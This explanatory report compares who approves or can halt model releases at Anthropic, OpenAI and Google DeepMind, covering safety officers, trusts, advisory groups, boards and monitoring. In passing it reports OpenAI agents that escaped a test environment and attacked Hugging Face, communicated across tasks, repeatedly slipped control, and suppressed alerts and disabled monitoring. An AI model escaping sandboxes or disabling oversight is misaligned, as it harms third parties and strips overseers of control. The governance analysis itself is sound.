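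Suppose tests show that a new model could replace the few specialists able to design a novel biological weapon, and that a well-funded group could get past its filters. A rival already sells a model with the same abilities and weaker filters. Anthropic's staff conclude that the overall risk is high, but that holding back the model would barely reduce it, because the group could use the rival's instead. They add that revenue from the model would pay for safety research. Both the board and the LTBT would have to approve a decision to release the model on these grounds.

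The report would also have to describe how rivals' models and protections compare with Anthropic's, and how much that comparison influenced Anthropic's assessment. It would have to set out any benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the staff had concluded instead that the filters kept the risk low regardless of what rivals did, the chief executive and the RSO could have approved the report without the other two bodies.

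This exception gives the LTBT its clearest approval right over a model. Because approval must be explicit, the trustees could hold up the decision by doing nothing, and a board vote would not replace their consent. Anthropic introduced the rule as part of an approach that lets it consider other developers' conduct. A company can almost always find a competitor that seems more careless, so it makes sense to require outside consent when the company's argument relies heavily on that comparison.

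The trigger is weak because the policy does not name anyone to decide whether marginal risk analysis plays a major role. Normally the chief executive and the RSO would make that judgment when they reviewed the report, and answering yes would end their exclusive control over the decision. They could sincerely answer no, believing that the company's safeguards were the main reason for going ahead and its rivals' behaviour only a supporting one. The board and the LTBT could challenge that judgment when they received the report, but the chief executive and the RSO would already have approved it. The board can also change the policy after consulting the LTBT, without the trustees' consent.

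### How version 2.2 differed

The chief executive and the RSO also made the final decisions under the previous version of the policy, and Anthropic describes its current governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. The larger change is in what the two must decide.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that May, Anthropic presented the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Dangerous capabilities required corresponding safeguards. Staff had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from a capability threshold, and they recorded the evidence in reports on capabilities and safeguards. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had undertaken to pause if it could not put adequate protections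 in place in time.

Under that version, an RSO who wanted to refuse a model could point to a threshold and a missing safeguard. A chief executive who disagreed would have had to argue that the model had not crossed the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. Version 3.4 replaced the unconditional commitment to pause with narrower ones, and the RSO now has to show that the analysis is inadequate or that the benefits do not justify the risks. Reasonable people can disagree about such a judgment for a long time, and a determined chief executive can usually make some case for the benefits.

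The older rules relied more on judgment in practice than they appeared to. In February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. But it acknowledged that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. A clear rule gives the RSO less support when nobody can measure whether a model has triggered it. Under the current version, Anthropic partly compensates by publishing more of its reasoning and by involving the board and the LTBT when it relies on a comparison with its rivals.

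### Who has held the post

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint an RSO, and it has kept the position in every version since. The first RSO was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was also chief technology officer. When the company published version 2.0 in October 2024, it announced that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and its chief science officer, would succeed him. Version 3.4 does not name the current RSO.

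Both men had far more power than the phrase "member of staff" suggests. Kaplan was still chief science officer in November 2026, with responsibilities in technical research, model evaluation and risk reduction, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). That month, McCandlish wrote that he led much of the company's safety work, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

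A co-founder has informal protection that an ordinary compliance officer lacks. Anthropic's seven co-founders are due to control a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters after the company goes public, and Amodei would find it awkward to dismiss one of them over a safety objection. But a co-founder also has a large personal stake in the company's success. An RSO who leads scientific research may also have to judge models that his own colleagues built, which again raises the problem of an owner reviewing their own work.

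The policy gives the RSO very little formal protection. It does not specify who appoints the RSO, whom the RSO reports to, how long the RSO serves or on what grounds the company may remove one. An RSO who refused to approve a model could therefore lose the post to someone more willing. The Director of Naval Reactors, by comparison, has an eight-year term that can be cut short only if two cabinet secretaries agree. Anthropic's board might well object if the company replaced its RSO during a dispute, but the policy does not require the company to get the board's consent or even to announce the change.

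### Complaints, including complaints about the RSO

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can report it to the RSO, and the company must also let them report it to at least one other executive who is not the RSO's subordinate. If the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. An employee who thought the RSO had approved a model without reading the evidence could therefore report this to a board member.

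Anthropic commits to investigating each report promptly, correcting any breach it finds and protecting the person who reported it from retaliation. It updates the board every quarter on all reports of possible breaches, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public. In early 2026 it expanded its reporting channels and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

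These rules help less when the chief executive is the one suspected of a breach. The scaling policy guarantees that complaints about the RSO can go to a board member, but it does not guarantee this for complaints about the chief executive. If Amodei released a model over the RSO's refusal and an engineer reported it, the RSO could receive the report and begin to address it, but would be investigating a superior in a dispute that involved them both. The board would learn of the report by the next quarterly update, but the model might already have been in use for weeks.

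An outside firm also reviews the company's compliance with its main procedures roughly once a year. It could presumably find that a required approval was missing, but its review does not cover whether the chief executive and the RSO were right to approve a model.

### The trust's power over external review

The LTBT gained several powers in April 2026, when version 3.2 of the policy took effect. It can now request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must carry out the review, publicly or privately. Anthropic also needs the trustees' approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief the trustees regularly. Before version 3.2, the policy did not authorise the LTBT to call for a review or reject a reviewer it considered too friendly to the company.

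Even without such a request, Anthropic must obtain a review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The RSO can apparently make the finding about omitted information alone. This may be the RSO's clearest power under the policy to act without the chief executive, but it leads to a review and does not stop the model.

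Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals doing the review must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers receive the report within a week after it goes to the board and the LTBT, with only the redactions that the law requires, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the RSO have normally approved the report by then. Anthropic hopes to move towards completing external reviews before the board and the LTBT consider a report, but does not yet require this.

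METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently served as an outside reviewer for one part of Anthropic's August report, with access to a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is serious because some of the policy's strictest rules depend on whether the models have crossed that threshold. However, METR published its review in November and had no power to hold back a model in the meantime. Anthropic could also remove confidential material from METR's published work. McCandlish said the extensive redactions in METR's wider study of the company's research were necessary to avoid helping others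 go faster, but accepted that they made the work harder to check.

### The trust's power over the board

The LTBT's greatest power is over who sits on the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its planned public share sale, explains that the LTBT can generally elect and remove the directors for a majority of the authorised seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the LTBT cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to work through the directors, replacing them if necessary with people prepared to confront him.

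According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the arrangements before the share sale, the LTBT could fill four of the board's seven authorised seats, but one of those four was vacant in October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the LTBT and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the board had split along those lines over a Risk Report that relied on marginal risk, Amodei could have carried the vote in favour of his own proposal. The LTBT's separate right to approve such a report would then have been decisive. The trustees could also have changed the balance by filling the vacant seat.

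According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the LTBT fills. The scaling policy gives the committee no approval right of its own, so its members can act on a Risk Report only as part of the full board.

### Is the trust a weak check?

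Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, thinks the LTBT will matter little while the founders remain. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders run the company more or less indefinitely and, together with employees, overrule the trustees. A special share will give the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz also argues that the LTBT looks competent at governance but not equipped to judge AI safety. Its current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health.

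The agreement that governs the LTBT is not public, which adds to the doubt. loops presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust in some way. If so, the trustees might hesitate to use a power when doing so could provoke the shareholders into dissolving the trust.

Anthropic answers that the trustees are meant to be independent and financially disinterested, with expertise that includes AI safety and national security, and that the founders are especially well placed to protect the company's mission. The founders' majority does not extend to electing the directors whom the LTBT chooses. According to loops, before the share sale the company's certificate of incorporation had no provision letting other shareholders override the LTBT, and the LTBT's special share could not be converted into an ordinary one without its consent.

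Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different powers. The LTBT is well placed to change the company's leadership over months, if the trustees become convinced that the leadership is reckless and the founders do not find a way around them, but it is poorly placed to stop a particular model next week. The trustees have no right to withhold consent except when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, and they depend on the company's briefings and reports for most of their information. An RSO who had refused to approve a release and lost the argument could ask them for help, but unless the exception applied, they could only question the decision, request a review or start replacing directors.

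## At OpenAI, who advises, who decides and who can stop a release?

If OpenAI's safety reviewers and chief executive disagree about a release, the chief executive decides under the company's written rules. Anthropic's written rules leave that question open. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only recommend. But the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt a release under terms that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The committee may not be able to stop a training run or internal use, and it may not hear of a dispute in time.

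| Who | Part in a release decision | Kind of right | Who can set the result aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | Assesses the model and its safeguards, then makes a recommendation | Advisory | The chief executive or a designee |
| Chief executive or a designee | Accepts or rejects the recommendation | Final decision within the company's management | The SSC or the board |
| SSC | Oversees safety decisions and can require protections or halt the release | Approval, under a contract | Probably the full board of the OpenAI Foundation |

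### From test results to a recommendation

Suppose OpenAI had built the model in the Friday example, which helped ordinary users with a cyberattack. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff start with automated tests. For each test, they set in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a dangerous level. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.

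The SAG decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, taking the test scores into account without being bound by them. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The SAG can also ask for a "deep dive" before deciding, which might include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation.

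A model that the SAG places at the High level also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways the release could lead to severe harm, match each one to a protection, and explain how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend the release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a different kind of release. For Friday's model, it might suggest giving access only to vetted security professionals.

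None of these options is a flat refusal; the closest is a finding by the SAG that the model should not be released on the proposed terms. OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This may make executives more willing to listen, but it also steers the group towards finding conditions under which a model can be released.

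The SAG decides some questions itself. It approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a dangerous capability could lead to severe harm and shape what staff test for. It also decides when to order deeper tests of a model that may be close to the Critical level. But the framework gives the chief executive "all final decisions," so the chief executive may be able to overrule even these choices.

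The group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence but does not have to. In December 2025 OpenAI announced another advisory body, a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*.

### Who "Leadership" is

Every SAG recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership," which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That one person may approve or reject the recommendation, and decides whether to release a model and whether to accept the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. The same person is responsible for providing the resources to build those safeguards. The framework does not restrict who the designee can be, so the chief executive could choose the executive in charge of the product under review.

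Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and Leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some continuity. They also let a chief executive replace an adviser when the year ends, whereas a Navy Secretary who wants a new Director of Naval Reactors may have to wait up to eight years. The chair, which OpenAI expects to rotate, makes any final decisions the group needs, so a split among the members need not delay the advice. The framework does not fix the group's size, reserve seats for outsiders or limit the grounds for removing a member.

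The framework has a fast track for rare cases when a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for example if staff discover that a model is less safe than they thought. OpenAI can then ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate with Leadership on any immediate response. The fast track gets the advice to the chief executive sooner, but it does not give the chair emergency power to stop anything.

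Leadership can decide without the SAG, so a release can go ahead even if the group hasn't given a recommendation. The chief executive could withdraw a model within an hour of an alarming test result, or, if impatient to launch, release one before the SAG had finished its work.

In the Friday example, the model is released unless somebody above the chief executive intervenes. The chief executive must still follow the framework's rule that a High model have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, but can disagree with the SAG about what is sufficient. The SAG's best protection is the written record, because OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the group receives, along with its decision and reasoning.

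### How the procedure changed after 2023

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework, a "beta" version, in December 2023. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, the framework set up the SAG and a dedicated Preparedness team, and limited the release or further development of a model based on its level of risk. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the team's work as identifying, forecasting and quantifying advanced capabilities and possible catastrophic risks.

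Leadership already made the decisions in 2023, and the board could already reverse them. The main procedural difference is in what the board is told. In 2023, OpenAI said the SAG would send its reports to Leadership and the board at the same time. The April 2025 version does not include that promise. It gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and allows it to review decisions and demand reports, but the SSC has to know there is something to ask about before it can demand a report.

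The test for release also changed. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests after adding safeguards to see whether the model's score had fallen. In the 2025 version it called this approach flawed, because a lower score is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a clever attacker. The SAG now assesses each safeguard on its merits. This is probably a better way to measure safety, but it gives the group less concrete evidence to cite in an argument with the chief executive. Two people can read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether the remaining risk is small enough, whereas they can easily check whether a score is above a threshold.

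In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document's section on the allocation of responsibility mostly covers which company is responsible for what. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees risk for European purposes, but the section does not give it an express power to halt a release. The document refers readers to the 2025 Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment, so the chief executive's authority is unchanged.

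The SAG has a smaller role in the newer document. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, "as informed by" the recommendations of the SAG and outside experts, "as available and appropriate." A model whose risks are acceptable "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, but the document does not name the person who approves it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, pointed out in September that the newer document left out the SAG's responsibility for determining threat models, capability thresholds and the adequacy of safeguards. The newer document partly addresses this by referring back to the older framework, which still requires the SAG to assess capabilities and remaining risk. But the campaign also noted that it matters which document a duty appears in, because OpenAI faces penalties under Californian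 law for breaching the newer one.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The SAG relies on staff for its reports, so the dispute over the Preparedness team is relevant to the quality of its advice. The *Financial Times* dated the team's closure to the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

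OpenAI denies having disbanded the team. It told TNW that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW added the denial to its article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report by then.

The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. Both describe specialists who are each responsible for one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether those specialists still make up a team. Specialists who work beside the engineers may understand a model better than a central office does, and a central office's warnings can be filed and ignored. But a single, separate team is less exposed to product deadlines and can see how risks combine, as when a model's hacking skills would let it disable the monitoring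 meant to catch other misuse. Jain could provide some of that overall view if the specialists answer to her in practice as well as on paper.

OpenAI could have disbanded the Preparedness team without breaking its written framework. The 2025 text gives duties to the SAG, Leadership and the head of the safety organisation, but none to a Preparedness team by name. The May 2026 document mentions a Head of Preparedness as one of several officials who can propose changes to it. The SAG's formal position is therefore the same whichever account is true. The public cannot easily tell whether the reports the SAG receives have become better or worse.

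### The committee above the company

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member, so he helped oversee decisions that the Preparedness Framework assigned to him. In September 2024 the board re-formed the committee without Altman and gave it authority to delay releases. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

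The committee's position became more important when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The nonprofit that controls it is now called the OpenAI Foundation. As long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation decides whether to give up those shares.

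The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the reorganisation because it affected a charity's assets, and each agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments. The most detailed public terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. The memorandum places the SSC under the Foundation, not the company, and confirms that the committee can require protective measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

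That last provision makes the SSC's power unusually broad. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would normally justify a refusal by arguing that a risk assessment was inadequate or that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. The SSC could stop a release even if it accepted every test result and agreed that the model complied with the Preparedness Framework.

The memorandum also requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the campaign group Not For Private Gain considered the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to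 OpenAI's charitable mission, and accepted that the Foundation had the power to halt a release.

By September 2026 the campaign was more cautious and wrote that the SSC "supposedly" had an effective approval right. Neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority was public, and the memorandum uses the language of both an approval right and a power to halt. An approval right would prevent a model's release until the committee agreed, even if the delay came from a missed meeting, whereas a power to halt would let the release go ahead unless the committee acted. The memorandum also describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the reorganisation, but outsiders never knew what that practice was. Kolter has testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay and that nobody pushed back. The committee therefore has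 some power in practice, but these requests do not show what would happen if someone resisted.

### Whom the chair answers to

The SSC's chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. Kolter therefore answers to the Foundation's board, not to Altman as chief executive or to the company's shareholders. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given about AI safety and security.

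These rights help Kolter only with matters that reach the company's board. The chief executive can approve a release alone, and the California Attorney General's terms do not expressly require that Kolter receive the SAG's objections before launch. Whether he receives them in time would depend on the unpublished contract or on OpenAI's usual practice.

The two boards also overlap more than the organisation chart suggests. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that Kolter was still the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards since the reorganisation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes terms that required at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, to be outside the company's board within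 a year, a deadline that fell in late October 2026. The California terms set the same minimum.

Directors who sit on both boards have divided duties in most business matters, but OpenAI has tried to remove the conflict on safety. The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. Those who serve on both boards must also take annual training on their duties. If the SSC delayed a profitable model, the company's board could not lawfully use the lost revenue as a reason to object. It could still argue that the mission required a prompt release, for example because defenders needed the model to find flaws before criminals did.

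### Could the full board reverse the committee?

OpenAI's board can probably overrule its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), although the public documents do not settle this. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action. That passage directly follows the description of the SSC's oversight of Leadership, so it reads most naturally as a power to correct the chief executive. It does not mention the board correcting its own committee.

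However, the SSC draws its authority from a written resolution of the Foundation's board, and a board can ordinarily amend or withdraw what it has delegated to a committee. The California Attorney General's memorandum allows for this possibility, since it requires the Foundation to give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, rather than to get consent. But the memorandum also states that the SSC "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. If the Foundation's directors removed that power during a dispute, California could argue that they had broken the agreement, which neither side can end alone.

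The company's own board has less power over the SSC. It does not appoint the committee and, if the contract follows the memorandum, cannot simply overrule it. The practical danger is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. Directors who disliked an SSC decision could use their seats on the Foundation's board to change the committee's mandate or membership. They would also owe their duties to the mission in that role, and they would have to explain the change to two attorneys general.

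A lack of staff may limit the committee more than anyone's power to reverse its decisions does. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone specifically to help them oversee the company. The Foundation can get staff from the company, which must provide the staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But staff on loan from the company would be reviewing their employer's work, and perhaps work they did themselves.

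### Training and internal use

The public terms are clearest about releases. The SSC's general task is to oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment," which includes training. Its approval right covers company actions on safety and security "as described above," so it could extend to a decision to start or continue a dangerous training run. But the sentence about halting mentions only releases. The phrase "up to and including halting the release" could set the upper limit of the committee's powers or give one example of the protective measures it may require.

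The broader reading is more convincing, because it would be odd for the SSC to oversee development and approve safety-related actions yet be unable to require a pause in the most dangerous development work. But a company that wanted to resist a pause could rely on the narrower wording. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.

The Hugging Face attack shows why this matters, because the models involved were under test and none of the decisions that led to the attack was a decision to release. As early as May, staff noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other, but did not understand the significance. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about these warnings.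 OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack, which is useful but comes after the damage.

California has since sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

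### Stopping work after an alarm

Since the attack, some of OpenAI's staff have had a more immediate way to stop a model than the SAG or the SSC has. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company expanded its automated monitoring of training and testing. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

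A training task with an unresolved alarm is supposed to stop, whereas the chief executive may go ahead while the SAG is still deliberating. The rule covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol can use tools. OpenAI later extended it to all tool use by Astra, the more capable model it was then preparing.

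OpenAI has also built a system called the Control Room. It can cut off further output from a research task within 35 seconds of receiving an order to stop, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build an off switch into each project.

These stops are fast, but an engineer who pauses one task because of an alarm is responding to an incident, not deciding whether the model is too dangerous to develop. The published account does not specify who may restart the work if the safety and research teams disagree. These stops also depend on the alarm going off, and according to the Associated Press, California's attorney general noted OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

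### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it classified Astra as Critical under the existing text.

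OpenAI's framework requires the company to specify safeguards before it continues developing a Critical model, but does not describe those safeguards. OpenAI introduced protections for Astra, including isolated test environments and tighter limits on Astra's access to networks and tools. Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising these protections instead of applying a standard set in advance. The lack of a standard makes it harder for the SAG to tell a chief executive that the safeguards fall short.

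OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further on training, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to make these documents safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. It said it was working on a framework to turn these practices into formal rules. If the framework gives somebody the right to reject a safety case, OpenAI will have a formal check on training, where its current rules are weak.

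OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by late November 2026, so the April 2025 decision procedure is the latest public one. It predates the reorganisation and does not mention the SSC's power to halt a release. Read alone, it suggests that the committee mainly reviews decisions and asks for reports.

OpenAI's post of 18 November adds to the uncertainty. The company wrote that its determinations about whether a model's protections are sufficient at each stage "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group." "May" could mean that staff choose which decisions to take to the group, or that some decisions are too minor to need it. "Reviewed with" is also vaguer than "reviewed by," because the group could be making a formal recommendation or just joining a discussion. The same sentence mentions SSC oversight of these determinations, and "may" could apply to that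 too.

The wording leaves the 2025 framework in force. Under that framework, the SAG must receive a Capabilities Report on every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. The framework also covers agents for internal use if they substantially advance the state of the art. Letting staff skip review of covered models at will would conflict with these published rules. The wording matters more for decisions the framework covers poorly, such as whether to resume a training run or give an internal model access to more of the company's systems. If staff can make those decisions without the SAG, there will be no SAG recommendation on file for the chief executive to reject, and the SSC will have one less reason to ask about them.

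## Which Google DeepMind body approves a release, and what does its responsibility council do?

Google DeepMind, the division of Google that develops the Gemini models, has a Launch Review forum that "approves model releases," according to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026). The division's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) seems to be mainly advisory. It evaluates projects against the AI Principles, Google's published statement of how it intends to develop AI. Google's policy on severe risks also requires an "appropriate governance function" to approve some releases, but it does not identify that function.

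The bodies are easy to confuse, partly because two of them have "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in their names. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The table gives the leaders as of March 2026.

| Body | Leader | Members | Remit | Stated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice-president for responsibility | Google DeepMind insiders; no published list | Research, projects and collaborations, judged against the AI Principles | Evaluates and advises |
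| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | No published list | Extreme risks from powerful future systems | Works with the RSC; no current approval right stated |
| Launch Review forum | Not named | Not named | Launches of models | Approves releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Not named | Senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI | Makes recommendations to Alphabet's board and to management |

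### An adviser with a wide remit

Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety* calls the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) a "longstanding internal review group" and describes its work as "advising and partnering with research and product teams." The remit has been stable for some time. Belias (2024), the company's head of product policy and partnerships, described it in much the same words in *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*.

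The RSC can examine more than releases, including research projects and partnerships with other organisations that may never lead to a launch. Reviewers who see a project early can suggest a different design while changes are still easy to make, and engineers may be more open with reviewers who advise them than with reviewers who inspect their work. But the company does not say that a project must wait for the RSC's consent, or what happens when a team rejects its advice.

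The council also applies Google's company-wide AI Principles. Google revised them in 2025 and could revise them again, which would change what the council can object to.

If the model in the Friday example belonged to Google, the RSC could tell the team that releasing it would go against the AI Principles. The team would probably take this seriously, because Ibrahim, one of the council's chairs, is also the division's chief operating officer. But her ability to hold up the release would come from her executive post, since the company does not describe the council itself as having that power.

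### The forum that approves releases

Google's February report describes the Launch Review forum's role with a single verb, which is weak evidence of how the forum works. If a release needs the forum's approval, the forum can block it. Its members might vote, or a senior executive might decide after hearing from them. The report does not state whether safety staff belong to the forum or who can overrule it. If most members are executives responsible for delivering Gemini on time, its approval is largely a product decision in which safety is one consideration.

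The Launch Review forum reviews models. The applications that Google builds with them go through Google's launch systems, central reviews by risk experts and several forums of their own. If the Launch Review forum approved a model and another team later wanted to put it into an email service with looser filters, that decision would probably go to an application review, whose members may know the email service better than the model. Google does not explain when such a change would have to go back to the Launch Review forum.

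The company's account of Gemini 3 shows how much an outsider normally learns. Google published the results of its tests against its thresholds for severe risk and explained "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy." It also had independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, assess the model, and gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Readers can therefore examine the reasons for the decision, but the February report does not identify who "we" refers to, so they cannot tell whether the people who made the decision were independent of the team that built the model.

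### The two AGI councils

Legg, a scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which works closely with the RSC to protect the division's systems and research against extreme risks from future AGI. The council covers a narrower subject than the RSC, which considers everything in the AI Principles.

The AGI Futures Council has more senior members but less to do with any particular model. It discusses how to spread the benefits of AGI, priorities for safety and security, ambitious scientific projects, and national and international standards. Its role is advisory, and it offers "perspectives and recommendations" to Alphabet's board and management. Some of its members, though, are Alphabet directors with powers of their own. A director who heard something alarming at a council meeting could raise it with the full board, which is probably the council's most direct way to influence a release.

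### How the safety framework handles approval

The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, uses two kinds of threshold. A model reaches a critical capability level if, without protections, it may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Tracked capability levels, new in this version, cover harm that is significant but not severe.

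Staff test a new frontier model before its first release outside Google. If it has reached either kind of threshold, they develop safeguards and assess the risk that remains. For a model at a critical level, they must also argue in a written safety case that the safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The governance function then reviews this work, and Google can release the model "only after" the function finds the remaining risk acceptable. If staff later make a material change to the safety case, for example after an incident, they must resubmit it to the function.

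This is an approval right. The model stays inside the company until the function decides, so inaction prevents release. OpenAI's chief executive, by contrast, can release a model without waiting for the company's Safety Advisory Group. But Google's rule has several limits.

The first limit is that Google automatically treats a model that has reached neither kind of threshold as acceptable for release under the framework. This matters for Friday's model because Google has set a critical level for cyberattacks but no tracked level. If staff concluded that the model fell just short of the critical level, the framework would not require anyone to approve its release, though the Launch Review forum would presumably still have to approve it. Whoever decides whether a model has reached a threshold therefore has a good deal of power, and the framework does not name that person or group either.

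Internal use gets less scrutiny. The governance function must approve "high-risk" internal deployments, such as using a model to automate AI research or build Google's security infrastructure, but only for models that have reached a threshold for AI research or misalignment. Google considers its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient against employees who might misuse a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. It also counts any release restricted to Google employees as internal, so a model could reach staff across Google without counting as an external deployment.

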